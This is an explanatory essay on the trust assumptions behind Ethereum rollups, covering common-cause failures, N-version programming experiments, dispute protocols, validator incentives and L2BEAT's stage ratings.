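Stage 1 is the safest choice over a wide range of failure rates for the proof system. Users would be better off without the council only if that rate were below about one in 41,000.

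Buterin concludes that stage 0 is "pretty much never justified". The main objection he reports is that six of eight members may be too slow to sign when a serious bug appears. He proposes letting any single member delay withdrawals for a week or two while the others gather. He also warns against hurrying to stage 2, especially if doing so takes time away from improving the proof system.

The model is a simplification, as Buterin says, and its exact switching points deserve little weight. He assumes that each member has a 10% chance of breaking but does not say over what period. A council whose members each have a 10% chance of breaking this year is far less safe than one whose members each have a 10% chance of ever breaking. The results also depend heavily on this figure. Lowering it to 5% cuts the upper switching point from 7.1% to about 3.3% and the lower one from 0.0024% to about 0.00004%,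 a sixtyfold drop.

Using one probability for both kinds of failure also distorts the estimates. Council members who are honest but hard to reach would fail to rescue a rollup more often than the model predicts, and would almost never force through a false result.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Buterin lists "common mode failures" among the model's weaknesses, since members could collude, or the same hack or threat could affect all of them. It would also be very hard to confirm by observation that members fail independently, because a risk of 0.0023% means about one failure in 43,000 trials, and there are not that many councils to observe. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments on safety-critical programs cannot justify an assumption of independence at very low failure rates, and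 that subjective arguments are too weak to justify it as an axiom.

### Adding a common cause

Even a small common cause can swamp the binomial figure. Take five parties that each fail 10% of the time, in a system that comes to harm only if all five fail. If they are independent, the chance is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or once in 100,000.

Now suppose that a single event, such as a flaw in signing software that all five use, has a 2% chance of happening and makes all of them fail together. Each party still fails 10% of the time overall, so its own separate risk, r, must be a little lower than before:

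0.02 + 0.98 × r = 0.10, which gives r ≈ 8.16%.

The chance that all five fail is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816⁵ ≈ 0.020004, or about 2%.

The shared flaw makes total failure 2,000 times as likely as it would be if the parties failed independently, even though no party is less reliable. Nearly all of the risk comes from this flaw, so adding parties who use the same software barely reduces the risk. With fifty parties, the chance of total failure would still be 2%. Reducing the chance of the shared flaw to 1% would halve the risk.

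Examining the parties one at a time would not reveal the flaw, because each has the same 10% failure rate in both cases. The evidence is how often they fail together, which would be 1% of trials for two independent parties and about 2.7% for two parties with the common cause.

If the same 2% cause can break a whole council at once in Buterin's model, and each member's total risk stays at 10%, stage 1 is the safest design only when the proof system's failure rate is between about 2% and 5.7%. Below that range, stage 2 is safer. The switch to stage 2 therefore comes at a failure rate more than 800 times higher than in the original model.

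Buterin says that failures with a common cause make both stage 1 and stage 2 more attractive than his chart suggests. This is clearly right for stage 2, but for stage 1 it depends on how many council members the cause affects. A hack of the company behind the rollup might compromise four members of a stage 0 council, which is enough to take control. At stage 1, at least three members must come from outside that company, so the same hack could not supply the six signatures needed. A flaw in software that every member uses would compromise both councils equally.

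### Testing independence with 27 programs

The best-known test of whether separate parties fail independently used computer programs. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that the majority of programs give. By the mid-1980s, the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and some Swedish railway signals ran on pairs of separately written programs. Proponents hoped that different authors would make different mistakes, so that a majority would rarely be wrong at the same time and several ordinary programs could form an extremely reliable system.

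In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The instructors told the students not to discuss the work with one another.

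Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the shared mistakes they were looking for. They then ran all 27 programs on one million further cases. Each case produced 241 results, which they compared with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Any discrepancy counted as a failure.

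Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or in just under 1% of cases. Given the individual failure rates, two or more programs should have failed together in about 127 cases if their failures were independent, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such cases, including two in which eight programs failed. The total was about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, so chance was not a plausible explanation.

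The same check can be done on single pairs of programs in their tables. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times. If their failures were independent, they should have failed together about 2,297 × 936 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 2 times, but they failed together 325 times.

Copying is an unlikely explanation, since all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Some students had made the same errors. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder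 than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. If so, the common cause is the difficulty of the task, and keeping the programmers apart doesn't remove it.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on casual classroom programming and inadequate testing. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. They cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities that had also rejected independence. They did not claim that the result held for all software. Their programs had at most about a thousand lines, and all solved the same problem.

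The experiment is no reason to abandon voting. According to the reply, a single program failed in 0.07% of cases on average, and a majority vote among three programs failed in 0.004%. But three independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have had a wrong majority in only about 0.0001% of cases, so the real groups failed more than 30 times as often as the formula predicts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. They counted 429 joint failures, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

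These results are relevant to rollups, for which Buterin proposes combining several independent proof systems into one that might have a very low chance of breaking. But the teams building those systems would all implement the same rules for the same blockchain, and would probably find the same parts difficult. Multiplying the systems' separate failure rates would then underestimate the chance that the combined system fails. Council members may face a similar problem when they all have to interpret the same confusing transaction at short notice.

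### Combining the parts of a system

A common cause of failure can be an advantage in a system that needs every part to work. In the five-party example, the 2% common cause made it much more likely that all five would fail, but it reduced the chance of at least one failure from 41% (1 − 0.9⁵, for independent parties) to 36%. Each party fails as often as before, but the failures coincide more often, so there are more occasions when no party fails.

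This is the reasoning behind Felten's advice, in *Trust-efficient design*, to have the same parties store a rollup's data and check its results. Suppose each job carries a 5% risk, and a failure of either is fatal. If the rollup gives the jobs to two independent groups, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

If one group does both jobs, and any failure on its part would ruin both, the risk is only 5%.

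Felten goes further, arguing that once users have accepted the risk of relying on some group, designers should look for other benefits the group could provide. For example, an optimistic rollup might rely on an outside committee to store its data, while anyone may check the results. Felten would let a quorum of the committee confirm results immediately, without the usual week's wait. A dishonest quorum could then approve a false result, but it could already do fatal damage through its control of the data, so in his view users get faster service without taking on a new risk.

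This holds only if the extra job doesn't make the group less reliable. A committee that can approve payments directly is a more attractive target for bribery, and the software for the new job may have flaws. In the example with two jobs, sharing is still worthwhile if the group's total risk stays below 9.75%. A designer who gives the same group more jobs should therefore re-estimate the 5% each time.

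Backups need the opposite treatment. A backup is useful because harm occurs only if both it and the main system fail. With two independent groups, each with a 5% risk, the chance is

0.05² = 0.25%.

If the same people run both and fail at both together, the chance is 5%, and the backup has achieved nothing.

| When harm occurs | Two independent groups | One group in both roles |
|---|---|---|
| If either part fails | 9.75% | 5% |
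| Only if both parts fail | 0.25% | 5% |

A designer who is unsure whether the groups need to back each other up is usually safer keeping them separate. Using one group where the system needed two makes the risk twenty times as high, while using separate groups where one would have been better roughly doubles it.

Ahmadvand and colleagues apply this to bridges, advising operators to keep the keys that move money separate from the keys that can stop the bridge. They also recommend limiting withdrawals in a given period. If the bridge allows an initial amount C, refills the allowance at a rate r and takes time Δ to stop an attack, a thief can take at most C + r × Δ, or everything in the bridge if that is less. With a $1 million allowance that refills at $1 million a day, and a stop after one hour, a thief could take at most about $1.04 million. At Ronin, where six days passed before anyone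 noticed the theft, the same limit would have held the loss to about $7 million. But if the stolen keys can also lift the limit, the thief can take everything.

In a stage 1 rollup, a bug in the proof system does harm only if the council also fails to correct it. Buterin multiplies 3.81% by q, which assumes that whatever breaks the proof system does not also break the council. But a hacker inside the rollup's company might be able to plant a bug and take over the keys of every council member who works there. Up to five of the eight members can work for the company, and any three of them can stop the council from correcting the bug.

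## Checking that one honest party would be enough

If ten independent watchers each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together about once in ten billion trials. Figures like this make 1-of-N an attractive grade to advertise, but they assume that one working watcher is enough to prevent the harm. Suppose the operator of an optimistic rollup reports a false balance in order to steal from its users. A single watcher will stop the theft only if six conditions hold:

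- The watcher can see the transactions behind the report.
- The watcher can afford to check them and to challenge the result.
- The watcher has a reason to bother.
- Enough time remains to object before the report becomes final.
- Nobody can keep the objection from arriving.
- The adjudicator, meaning whoever or whatever decides the dispute, can tell a true objection from a false one.

The same watcher has to meet all six conditions. If one person spots the fraud but can't pay for a challenge, and another could pay but isn't looking, neither counts as the one honest party. The real N may therefore be much smaller than the number of people allowed to object. For example, Base, a rollup, lets any operator challenge its ZK proofs, but the operator needs data feeds from both chains, a service that generates proofs and a key for sending transactions to the main chain.

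### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In a rollup, the main chain is the adjudicator, and it has to decide who is right without redoing all the work. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, showed how an adjudicator with little computing power can do this. In their method, refereed delegation of computation, several servers do the same job, and the adjudicator can find the correct answer if at least one of them is honest.

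Suppose two servers, A and B, run a program of 1,024 steps, and only A is honest. The state after each step is the contents of the computer's memory. Each server can summarise a state as a hash, a short code that in practice no two different states share. A and B agree on the starting state but give different hashes for the state after step 1,024.

The adjudicator asks both for their hash of state 512. If the hashes match, the disagreement began later. If they differ, it began at or before step 512. Either way, only 512 steps remain in dispute, and the adjudicator halves the range again. If B's record first goes wrong at step 700, the dispute runs like this:

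| Round | State compared | Do A and B agree? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

After ten rounds, the servers agree on state 699 and disagree on state 700. The adjudicator carries out step 700 itself and finds that A is right. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), a later version of the method, the adjudicator uses a log of the memory that the step reads and writes, so it never needs the whole state.

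B gains nothing by changing its answers partway through. The disputed range always starts at a state on which B agreed with A, so that state is correct, and ends at one on which B contradicted A, so B's version of it is false. Whatever B answers, the range shrinks to a single step that leads from a correct state to a false one. Doubling the length of the program adds only one round, so a billion steps take about 30 rounds. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version, describes a prototype called Quin that applied the method to Windows programs on live cloud servers.

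An honest server can still lose by failing to answer in time. *Dave* (2024), a dispute system for rollups, therefore keeps a claim in the overall dispute after it loses a match. An honest party in this system can lose a match by timeout, but never when the adjudicator checks a step.

### Getting the objection through

The usual seven-day challenge period protects against attackers who control enough of Ethereum's deposited coins to decide which blocks the chain accepts. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) studies a cheaper attack, in which the attacker pays block producers to leave out the challenger's transactions.

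They apply it to BoLD, Arbitrum's current dispute system. A week contains about 50,000 Ethereum blocks, and an estimated 2% of block producers let default software choose the transactions. To keep the challenger out of those roughly 1,000 blocks, the attacker has to buy the rest of the space at a higher price. At the block size of early 2025, the challenger's transaction took up a sixtieth of a block, so the attacker would have to spend at least $59 for every dollar the challenger offered.

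The challenger needs to get at most about 60 transactions through, so the attacker would have to win more than 940 of the 1,000 blocks. The attack would be expensive, but Berger and colleagues put the assets at stake on Arbitrum at around $10 billion. On a rough count of these 1,000 blocks alone, the challenger would have to bid about $180,000 per transaction, or about $11 million for 60 successful bids, before the attack cost more than the attacker could steal. The honest party in this 1-of-N system may therefore need a lot of money, or backers who have it.

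### Mixing secrets in a setup ceremony

Fraud proofs and trusted setups are the standard examples of 1-of-N systems. A fraud proof depends on a watcher who stays alert for as long as the rollup runs, while a participant in a trusted setup has to behave well only once.

The ceremony produces public numbers that depend on a secret nobody knows. In a toy version, the participants start from the public number 5 and replace each result with its remainder after division by 23. Ann picks the secret 3 and publishes 10, the remainder of 5³ = 125. Ben picks 4 and publishes 18, the remainder of 10⁴. Cat picks 5 and publishes 3, the remainder of 18⁵. The final number is the remainder of 5 raised to the power 3 × 4 × 5 = 60.

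If Ben destroys his 4, Ann and Cat know only that the power is 15 times an unknown number. They could try every possibility with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do so with numbers as large as those in real ceremonies.

Ethereum held such a ceremony for a scheme that lets rollups post their data more cheaply. Anyone who recovered the combined secret could forge proofs about the data.

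The ceremony ran for 208 days, from January to August 2023, and the Ethereum Foundation (2024) counted 141,416 contributions. Many came from linked addresses that a single person or group controlled, so the count is not the number of people. Such duplicates could corrupt the result of a majority vote, but they do no harm here, because someone with a thousand identities still cannot recover anyone else's secret.

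A shared flaw could have done more damage, because if the ceremony's website had generated predictable secrets, everyone who relied on it would have failed together. The organisers therefore arranged 14 special contributions that used other methods. One drew its random numbers from a chemical explosion and another from space, and some contributors could wipe and destroy their hardware afterwards. Anyone can use the public transcript to check that each contribution went in correctly, but it can't prove that anyone destroyed their secret. Contributors who destroyed their own secrets have the best assurance, since they don't need to trust any other contributor.

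### When checking does not pay

A watcher who finds a false report usually receives part of the liar's deposit. If the threat of losing that deposit stops people from lying, watchers earn nothing to cover the expense of checking. Self-interested watchers then stop checking, which makes lying profitable again, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma.

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, calculate where this leads with one party who makes reports and one who may check them. They use four amounts:

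- C is the cost of checking one report.
- R is the deposit that a liar loses to the checker if caught.
- L is what the checker loses if a false report goes through.
- U is what a successful liar steals.

Suppose a report is false with probability π. On average, checking it earns πR − C, and not checking it earns −πL. These are equal when

π = C / (R + L).

Now suppose the checker checks with probability α. Lying earns U(1 − α) − Rα on average, and honesty earns nothing extra. These are equal when

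α = U / (U + R).

In the stable outcome, both parties act unpredictably, at the two rates above. If the checker always checked, nobody would lie and the checks would waste money, but if it never checked, lying would always be profitable.

In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, a check costs $1, the liar's deposit is $1 million, the checker's is $100,000 and the rollup holds $1 billion. About one report in 1.1 million is false, and the checker examines 99.9% of reports, so about one report in 1.1 billion is false and gets through. They expect real systems to do better, since altruism or concern for their reputation leads some people to check.

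Larger penalties don't necessarily reduce successful fraud. Raising the liar's deposit to $10 million makes lying about nine times rarer, but the checker then has less to find, so the share of unchecked reports rises from 0.1% to about 1%. As a result, successful fraud becomes slightly more likely.

The reassuring figures depend on cheap checks. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, uses an example in which a check costs a twenty-fourth of the operator's deposit, and a successful challenger receives half of that deposit. By the same reasoning, one report in twelve is false. (Landis gives a rate of 29 in 96, but at that rate a validator would do better by checking every time, so the operator could not keep it up.)

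### Giving watchers a reason to check

Some people have their own reasons to check. Landis mentions frequent users who want to protect their transactions, and traders who need the rollup's data anyway. The designer has to change the rewards to get everyone else to check.

One remedy is for the main chain to check reports at random. To deter a self-interested liar, the probability of a check must exceed U / (U + R), which is 99.9% in the billion-dollar example. Random checking would therefore save almost nothing compared with checking every report.

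Planting deliberate errors works better in theory. If a designer plants false reports slightly more often than once in every 1.1 million reports, constant checking becomes worthwhile, and the lost deposits cost about 91 cents per report. But somebody has to pay for those deposits, and Landis points out that watchers might check only the operators they know to be planting errors. Landis also suggests hiding small rewards, or "Easter eggs", that only a proper check would uncover, but doesn't settle how to hide them.

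Mamageishvili and Felten propose a more specific test, the attention challenge. The operator withholds the result of the computation and publishes a puzzle. Each validator combines the puzzle, a private key and its own result to produce a number, and must post a reply only if the number is below a set threshold. A validator without the result can't tell whether a reply is due, and loses its deposit if it gets this wrong. With a $100,000 deposit and a $1 check, a validator that skips the check loses more on average than it saves once replies are due in more than about one round in 100,000. Payments to validators must also cover the cost of checking and the interest they forgo on their deposits, or nobody will sign up.

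The test detects whether a validator knows the result, but the validator could have got it from someone else. Ten validators could all pass by sharing the output of one faulty machine. Rewarding validators for agreeing with one another would be worse. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) warns that two parties who earn money for matching outputs may arrange to match without doing any work.

### More watchers, less watching

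Adding watchers may not make up for lazy ones. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Guards may slacken if they expect colleagues to cover for them, and every new guard is another potential thief with inside access.

In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, purely self-interested checkers also each check less when there are more of them. A single checker examines 99.9% of reports. With twelve, each examines only 43.7%, though the chance that at least one of them examines a given report is still 99.9%. False reports become nearly six times as common, because checkers who find the same fraud have to share the reward, so it takes more fraud to make checking worthwhile. Successful fraud rises from about one report in 1.1 billion to one in 190 million.

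The extra checkers are still useful when some are unavailable. If two of the twelve go offline, the chance that nobody checks a report rises from 0.1% to about 0.3%. If there is only one checker and it goes offline, nobody checks the report. A designer should therefore add enough checkers to cover absences, and expect little benefit from adding more.

This affects the choice between a fixed list of challengers and a system open to everyone. L2BEAT asks for at least five outside challengers even at its lowest stage, and for open participation at its highest. With a fixed list, outsiders can count the challengers and look for shared employers or suppliers. But if everyone on the list fails, a user who sees the fraud can do nothing about it. In an open system, users can challenge the fraud themselves, which brings those able to do so close to 0-of-N trust.

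Few outsiders will check reports just because they are allowed to, though. In the billion-dollar example, an outsider earns something only when a report is false and the regular checker has missed it. Even if the reward includes both deposits, the outsider earns an average of about a tenth of a cent per check, and each check costs a dollar.

Open systems also let in attackers. The original hope, according to *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* (Coutinho, 2024), was that anyone could secure a rollup by running the software on a laptop. But an attacker can use many identities to make false claims until the defenders run out of money. In *Fraud proofs war*, Donno (2024) calls this an exhaustion attack and says it makes matters much more complex than the single-honest-challenger assumption suggested. The most sensible arrangement is probably a few paid, independent watchers, with open participation as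 a backup and a dispute system that limits how much each false claim costs the defenders.

### Disputes on running rollups

Rollups in operation have provided little evidence on whether a lone challenger would succeed. Landis noted in 2023 that the verifier's dilemma was not yet a practical problem, because existing optimistic rollups had not opened the operator's role to others. OP Mainnet, one of the largest, had no working fraud proofs until June 2024, so its users depended on the operator's honesty. Even then, according to The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization*, its security council could return the system to a restricted list of participants if something went wrong. Arbitrum introduced BoLD in February 2025.

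Winning a dispute may not be enough either. On Kroma, a smaller rollup that closed in June 2025, an honest challenger also needed an honest security council. Anyone could challenge a report, but L2BEAT's *Kroma* records that the council could override the result of any challenge.

The known problems of 2026 concern faulty adjudicators. In January, an audit found flaws in Kona, a proof system that Optimism keeps as a fallback and other rollups also use. According to Celo, one of those rollups, one flaw could make legitimate proofs fail, and another could let a proof start from an incorrect earlier state and so support a false result. Only someone with a privileged role in running the rollup could exploit them. Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* dates the confirmed fixes to 19 February and their publication to 26 March, after the last affected operator had upgraded.

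The latest case comes from Scroll, which uses validity proofs. On 3 November 2026, someone seeking a bug bounty reported a flaw in Scroll's verifier, the program that decides whether to accept a proof. Scroll deployed a fix a week later and said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026).

In these 2026 cases, an auditor and a bug hunter found the errors first, and no watcher caught a thief. The outcome therefore depended on the few people capable of reading the code, whom Buterin counts as few-of-N. With a faulty adjudicator, a challenger could have met the other five conditions and still lost.

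### Disagreements that no machine can settle

Rollups can at least repair an adjudicator, because everyone agrees on what it should compute. Refereed delegation needs a starting point that both sides accept, a fixed rule for every step, and an adjudicator that can carry out any one step. Most disagreements about safety lack at least one of these.

Suppose two reviewers read the same test results for an AI model and disagree about whether it would help an amateur build a weapon. Careful questioning might trace the dispute to how persistent they expect the amateur to be, but no adjudicator can run that step to see who is right. A mechanical check could settle narrower points, such as whether the developer tested the version it released. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) extends the method to choosing the more accurate of two models, but its adjudicator can still look up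 a true answer when it needs one.

A group has to count objections if it has no adjudicator that can recognise a true one. Suppose ten reviewers must decide whether a developer may release a model. They face the same trade-off as the holders of a shared wallet. If any objection blocks the release, one honest reviewer can stop a dangerous model, but a safe one gets through only if all ten are honest. The group could instead appoint an official to decide which objections are sound. A dangerous model is then stopped only if at least one reviewer objects and the official believes the objection, so the arrangement is 1-of-10 for noticing the danger and 1-of-1 for acting on it.

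## How L2BEAT grades blockchain systems in practice

Few users will work out a rollup's honesty assumptions themselves, so most rely on published assessments. For rollups built on Ethereum, these usually come from L2BEAT, a research site. Since June 2023 it has sorted rollups into Stages 0, 1 and 2, an idea Buterin proposed in November 2022. L2BEAT roughly describes a Stage 0 rollup as fully controlled by a few organisations, a Stage 2 rollup as fully controlled by code, and Stage 1 as something in between.

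The grade matters to projects. Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* reported in August 2025 that Buterin had pledged to endorse only rollups at Stage 1 or above. IPTF's design guide for institutions, published on Ethereum's website, gives "L2Beat Stage 1 or higher" as an example of what regulators or trading platforms might demand.

### What each stage requires

To reach even Stage 0, a project must call itself a rollup, post its reports and data on Ethereum, publish software that lets outsiders rebuild its records, and have a working proof system. The other main requirements become stricter from stage to stage:

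| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit a fraud proof | At least five outside parties | Anyone, or a closed list that includes the security council | Anyone |
| Security council | No requirement | At least eight members, counting one organisation's keys once, with 75% approval for an immediate upgrade | May step in only for bugs that the chain itself can detect |
| Time for users to leave before an unwanted upgrade | No requirement | 7 days, unless the council makes the upgrade | 30 days, unless the upgrade fixes a detected bug |
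| Time to challenge a report (optimistic rollups) | No requirement | 5 days | 7 days |

The last two rows are separate waiting periods. The first gives watchers time to dispute a false report, and the second gives users time to withdraw their money if they dislike new code. A Stage 1 council can skip the second wait and replace the rollup's code immediately, so L2BEAT wants the council's members to be diverse, possibly from different companies and countries, and to disclose their names or pseudonyms.

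L2BEAT changed the Stage 1 challenge period from seven days to five on 30 April 2026. The seven days allowed for an attack by holders of most of Ethereum's deposited coins. Everyone else might need six days to move to a version of Ethereum without the attackers, and the dispute would take another day. In its *Stage 1 update*, L2BEAT drops this case for Stage 1 because it judges that Stage 1 users already face a likelier threat from a council with instant powers.

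The new minimum allows one day for an attacker who bribes block producers and four days for a network failure. Buterin had suggested an upper limit of 12 hours for a network failure, based on Ethereum's worst past incidents, so the four days are eight times his figure. The one-day allowance assumes a wealthy challenger, who would have to offer about $14 million to be sure of getting a transaction through in time against an attacker willing to spend $100 billion.

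A second change, announced in February 2026 in L2BEAT's *New Stage 1 requirements for L2 proving systems*, requires Stage 1 projects to publish the source code of their proof programs, with instructions for confirming that the versions in use match it. They also may not use a trusted setup that L2BEAT rates red. Lighter, a rollup for trading, would fail because it had not published the source of one verifier, and Facet V1, Zircuit and Loopring would fail because of their setups. The rule partly answers Spode's question about who verifies an advertised grade. Users can confirm that the published program is the one running, but somebody competent still has to read it for bugs.

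### The OP Mainnet case

In January 2025, L2BEAT concluded that OP Mainnet did not deserve the Stage 1 grade L2BEAT had given it seven months earlier. OP Mainnet had open fraud proofs and a 13-member council that needed ten votes to act, just above the 75% threshold. But the OP Foundation, which supports the project, could replace the open system with a fallback in which only the foundation could make or challenge reports. The fallback was meant for emergencies caused by bugs, and one had already occurred in August 2024.

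L2BEAT had originally accepted the switch because the council had a week to reverse any false report. L2BEAT's *Stages update* then described how the foundation could get around the council:

1. Switch to the restricted system.
2. Bribe four council members to do nothing.
3. Report a false balance.
4. Wait seven days.
5. Take all the money in the bridge.

With four members out of action, only nine could vote, and reversing the report took ten votes. The users therefore depended on ten of the 13 members being honest. Four honest members would have been enough to stop the council from stealing, but the council had to act to prevent this theft, and a high threshold made that harder. Under a 13-of-13 rule, the foundation would have had to bribe only one member to block the reversal, even though that rule looks safer.

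Bribing council members to do nothing is probably also easier than bribing them to steal, because signing a theft leaves a public record, while a member who misses a deadline can claim to have been ill.

The same weakness could allow censorship. On ZKsync Era, an administrator could add a filter that blocked transactions based on their sender, destination, amount or contents. The council could remove the filter through an upgrade, but a blocking minority could refuse, leaving the filter in place.

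L2BEAT responded with a rule based on harm to users. Apart from bugs, it must be impossible to block a withdrawal indefinitely or push through a false one without compromising at least 75% of the council. On a council of eight, that means six members, so any three honest members must be able to prevent both harms, and a rollup fails if its rescue plan needs six votes.

The principle also contains a 1-of-N assumption. If anyone with enough resources can submit reports, L2BEAT assumes that at least one party is always doing so, but not that this party will include everyone's transactions. Users therefore need another way to get their transactions included, usually a "forced transaction" sent through the main chain, which the rollup's operator cannot leave out.

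### Meeting the letter of the rule

Under the 2025 principle, a project could still reach Stage 1 without giving users such a tool if a small minority of its council could carry out a rescue. An attacker would then have to corrupt almost the whole council to prevent it. L2BEAT had suggested this arrangement for Starknet, a ZK rollup that planned to have its council include transactions the operator had censored. L2BEAT called it a "natural solution" to give that power to fewer than a quarter of the members. It also considered a stricter rule against relying on the council in this way, but left it out after discussing it with the projects.

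By December 2025, L2BEAT had changed its mind. In its *Stage 1 requirements update*, it complained that some projects, such as Starknet, Kinto and Scroll, increasingly used their councils to reach Stage 1 and were less interested in improving their proof systems or adding forced transactions.

On Starknet, any three of the 12 council members could take over the production of proofs if the usual operator stopped work or censored users. This would fail only if ten members refused, so it easily passed the 75% test. But producing proofs takes a lot of equipment and coordination, and L2BEAT doubted that the members could do it by themselves in time. The operator might also defeat the council's attempt by getting its own update in first. Nobody had specified how a censored user should contact the council. In Felten's terms, council members who mean well but cannot produce a proof are not honest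 parties for this purpose.

Kinto, which had lost its Stage 1 grade by then, had relied on its council to challenge false reports. Theft would have required all eight members to leave a false report unchallenged, and in theory this 1-of-8 assumption offers strong protection. L2BEAT preferred systems that let anyone challenge, but Kinto could not easily have allowed that because it used an older version of Arbitrum's dispute system, in which attackers can cause severe delays unless the list of challengers is closed. Arbitrum's developer discourages smaller chains from using the newer system, BoLD, because it requires large deposits.

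Scroll allowed a small group to pause the chain indefinitely in an emergency. A blocking minority of the council could then have kept users' money frozen, so Scroll gave another minority of the council the power to end the pause. L2BEAT's alternative was a pause that expires automatically, even if no council member acts, as on Base and OP Mainnet.

L2BEAT proposed a "walkaway test" to rule out these arrangements. The Stage 1 principle would have to hold even if the council permanently stopped acting. Councils could still fix bugs and approve upgrades. Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet and Ink already met the test.

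*Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update* was posted in reply on Starknet's forum and under L2BEAT's proposal. It argued that surviving without a council belongs in Stage 2, and that a new Stage 3 should cover protection from a malicious council. Otherwise, as L2BEAT had acknowledged, the only remaining difference between Stages 1 and 2 would be who can upgrade the code. Because forced transactions are slow and a trader can lose a position within seconds, the reply also proposed that Stage 2 require several operators to share the job of choosing transactions.

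The reply makes a good point about speed, and the walkaway test would not help such a trader. It is less convincing about what Stage 1 already promises. It says that users can recover under the existing model if a majority of the council is honest, but the 2025 principle requires that users be protected even if only just over a quarter of the council is honest. Both sides agree that a mature rollup should survive the loss of its council, but they disagree about how early the grades should require this.

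L2BEAT has not announced whether it will adopt the walkaway test. Its February 2026 rules excuse a project from publishing its proof-producing software if an honest minority of the council will always produce the proofs, an exemption that the test would have made pointless. As of the end of October 2026, the thread had no new posts after 22 December 2025, and *Methodology & Framework*, L2BEAT's index of its rule discussions, showed no later notice of adoption.

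### How many projects qualify

Many projects that called themselves rollups had no proof system, so their operators could take users' money. Under *The Recategorization*, L2BEAT has not counted such projects as rollups since 19 June 2025.

The same rules cover related systems that store their data away from Ethereum. If a committee vouches for the data, it needs at least five outside members, and one-third of its members must be enough to stop a false assurance. A six-member committee would need to require at least five signatures so that two honest members could stop a false assurance, since a 4-of-6 rule would take three.

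Of the 136 projects that L2BEAT reviewed, 26 kept their status, according to Bankless. L2BEAT moved the rest to a category called "Others". Eight projects held Stage 1 in August 2025: Arbitrum One, Base, Ink, Kinto, OP Mainnet, Scroll, Starknet and Unichain. Kinto had dropped out by December, and L2BEAT still treated the other seven as Stage 1 in its announcements between then and April 2026.

Few projects have reached Stage 1, but they hold most of the money. L2BEAT's *Value Secured* listed 22 rollups on 25 October 2026, with combined assets of about $31 billion. Arbitrum One, Base, Ink, OP Mainnet and Unichain, the five optimistic rollups that L2BEAT had named as Stage 1 in April, held 88% of those assets. Projects in the "Others" category still held $8 billion, so losing the "rollup" label did not drive away all their users.

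### Lessons for designing a rating

A single grade doesn't show which risk caused a system to fall short. OP Mainnet failed to meet the 2025 principle because somebody could have stolen money, and ZKsync Era because somebody could have censored users, but both would be labeled "not Stage 1". Separate grades for theft, freezing and censorship would be more useful to someone deciding whether to leave savings on a system for a year or use it for a quick payment.

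The label also doesn't cover risks from people outside the rollup. The trading system dYdX v3 held a Stage 1 grade, although its only token was USDC and Circle, which issues USDC, could have stopped anyone from withdrawing. L2BEAT responded by marking such specialised chains differently. L2BEAT's *Stages update proposal* of October 2025 suggested giving separate grades to a rollup and to the places where its tokens are held. At Facet, for example, nobody can change the core code, but a single key controls one of the two token stores.

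Published reasons make a rating easier to correct. L2BEAT justified its first grade for OP Mainnet by saying that the council could reverse a false report in time, which gave critics a specific claim to test. Disclosure also lets readers challenge exceptions. Arbitrum One's challenge period was only six days and eight hours because its settings assumed a new Ethereum block every 13 seconds, but the actual interval had dropped to 12. L2BEAT disclosed that it had let the rollup keep its Stage 1 rating despite falling below the seven-day minimum, because L2BEAT was already considering a shorter minimum.

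Projects with money at stake will look for the easiest way to pass, and the rating body should expect this from the start. "Gaming" is a slightly harsh word for what Starknet did, since L2BEAT had recommended the basic idea. The rule was flawed because it counted the members who could help without checking whether they could do the job. L2BEAT could have required a drill, which would be harder to satisfy on paper than a threshold. In the drill, three Starknet council members would have to produce a proof, without the company's help, for a user whom the operator had supposedly censored.

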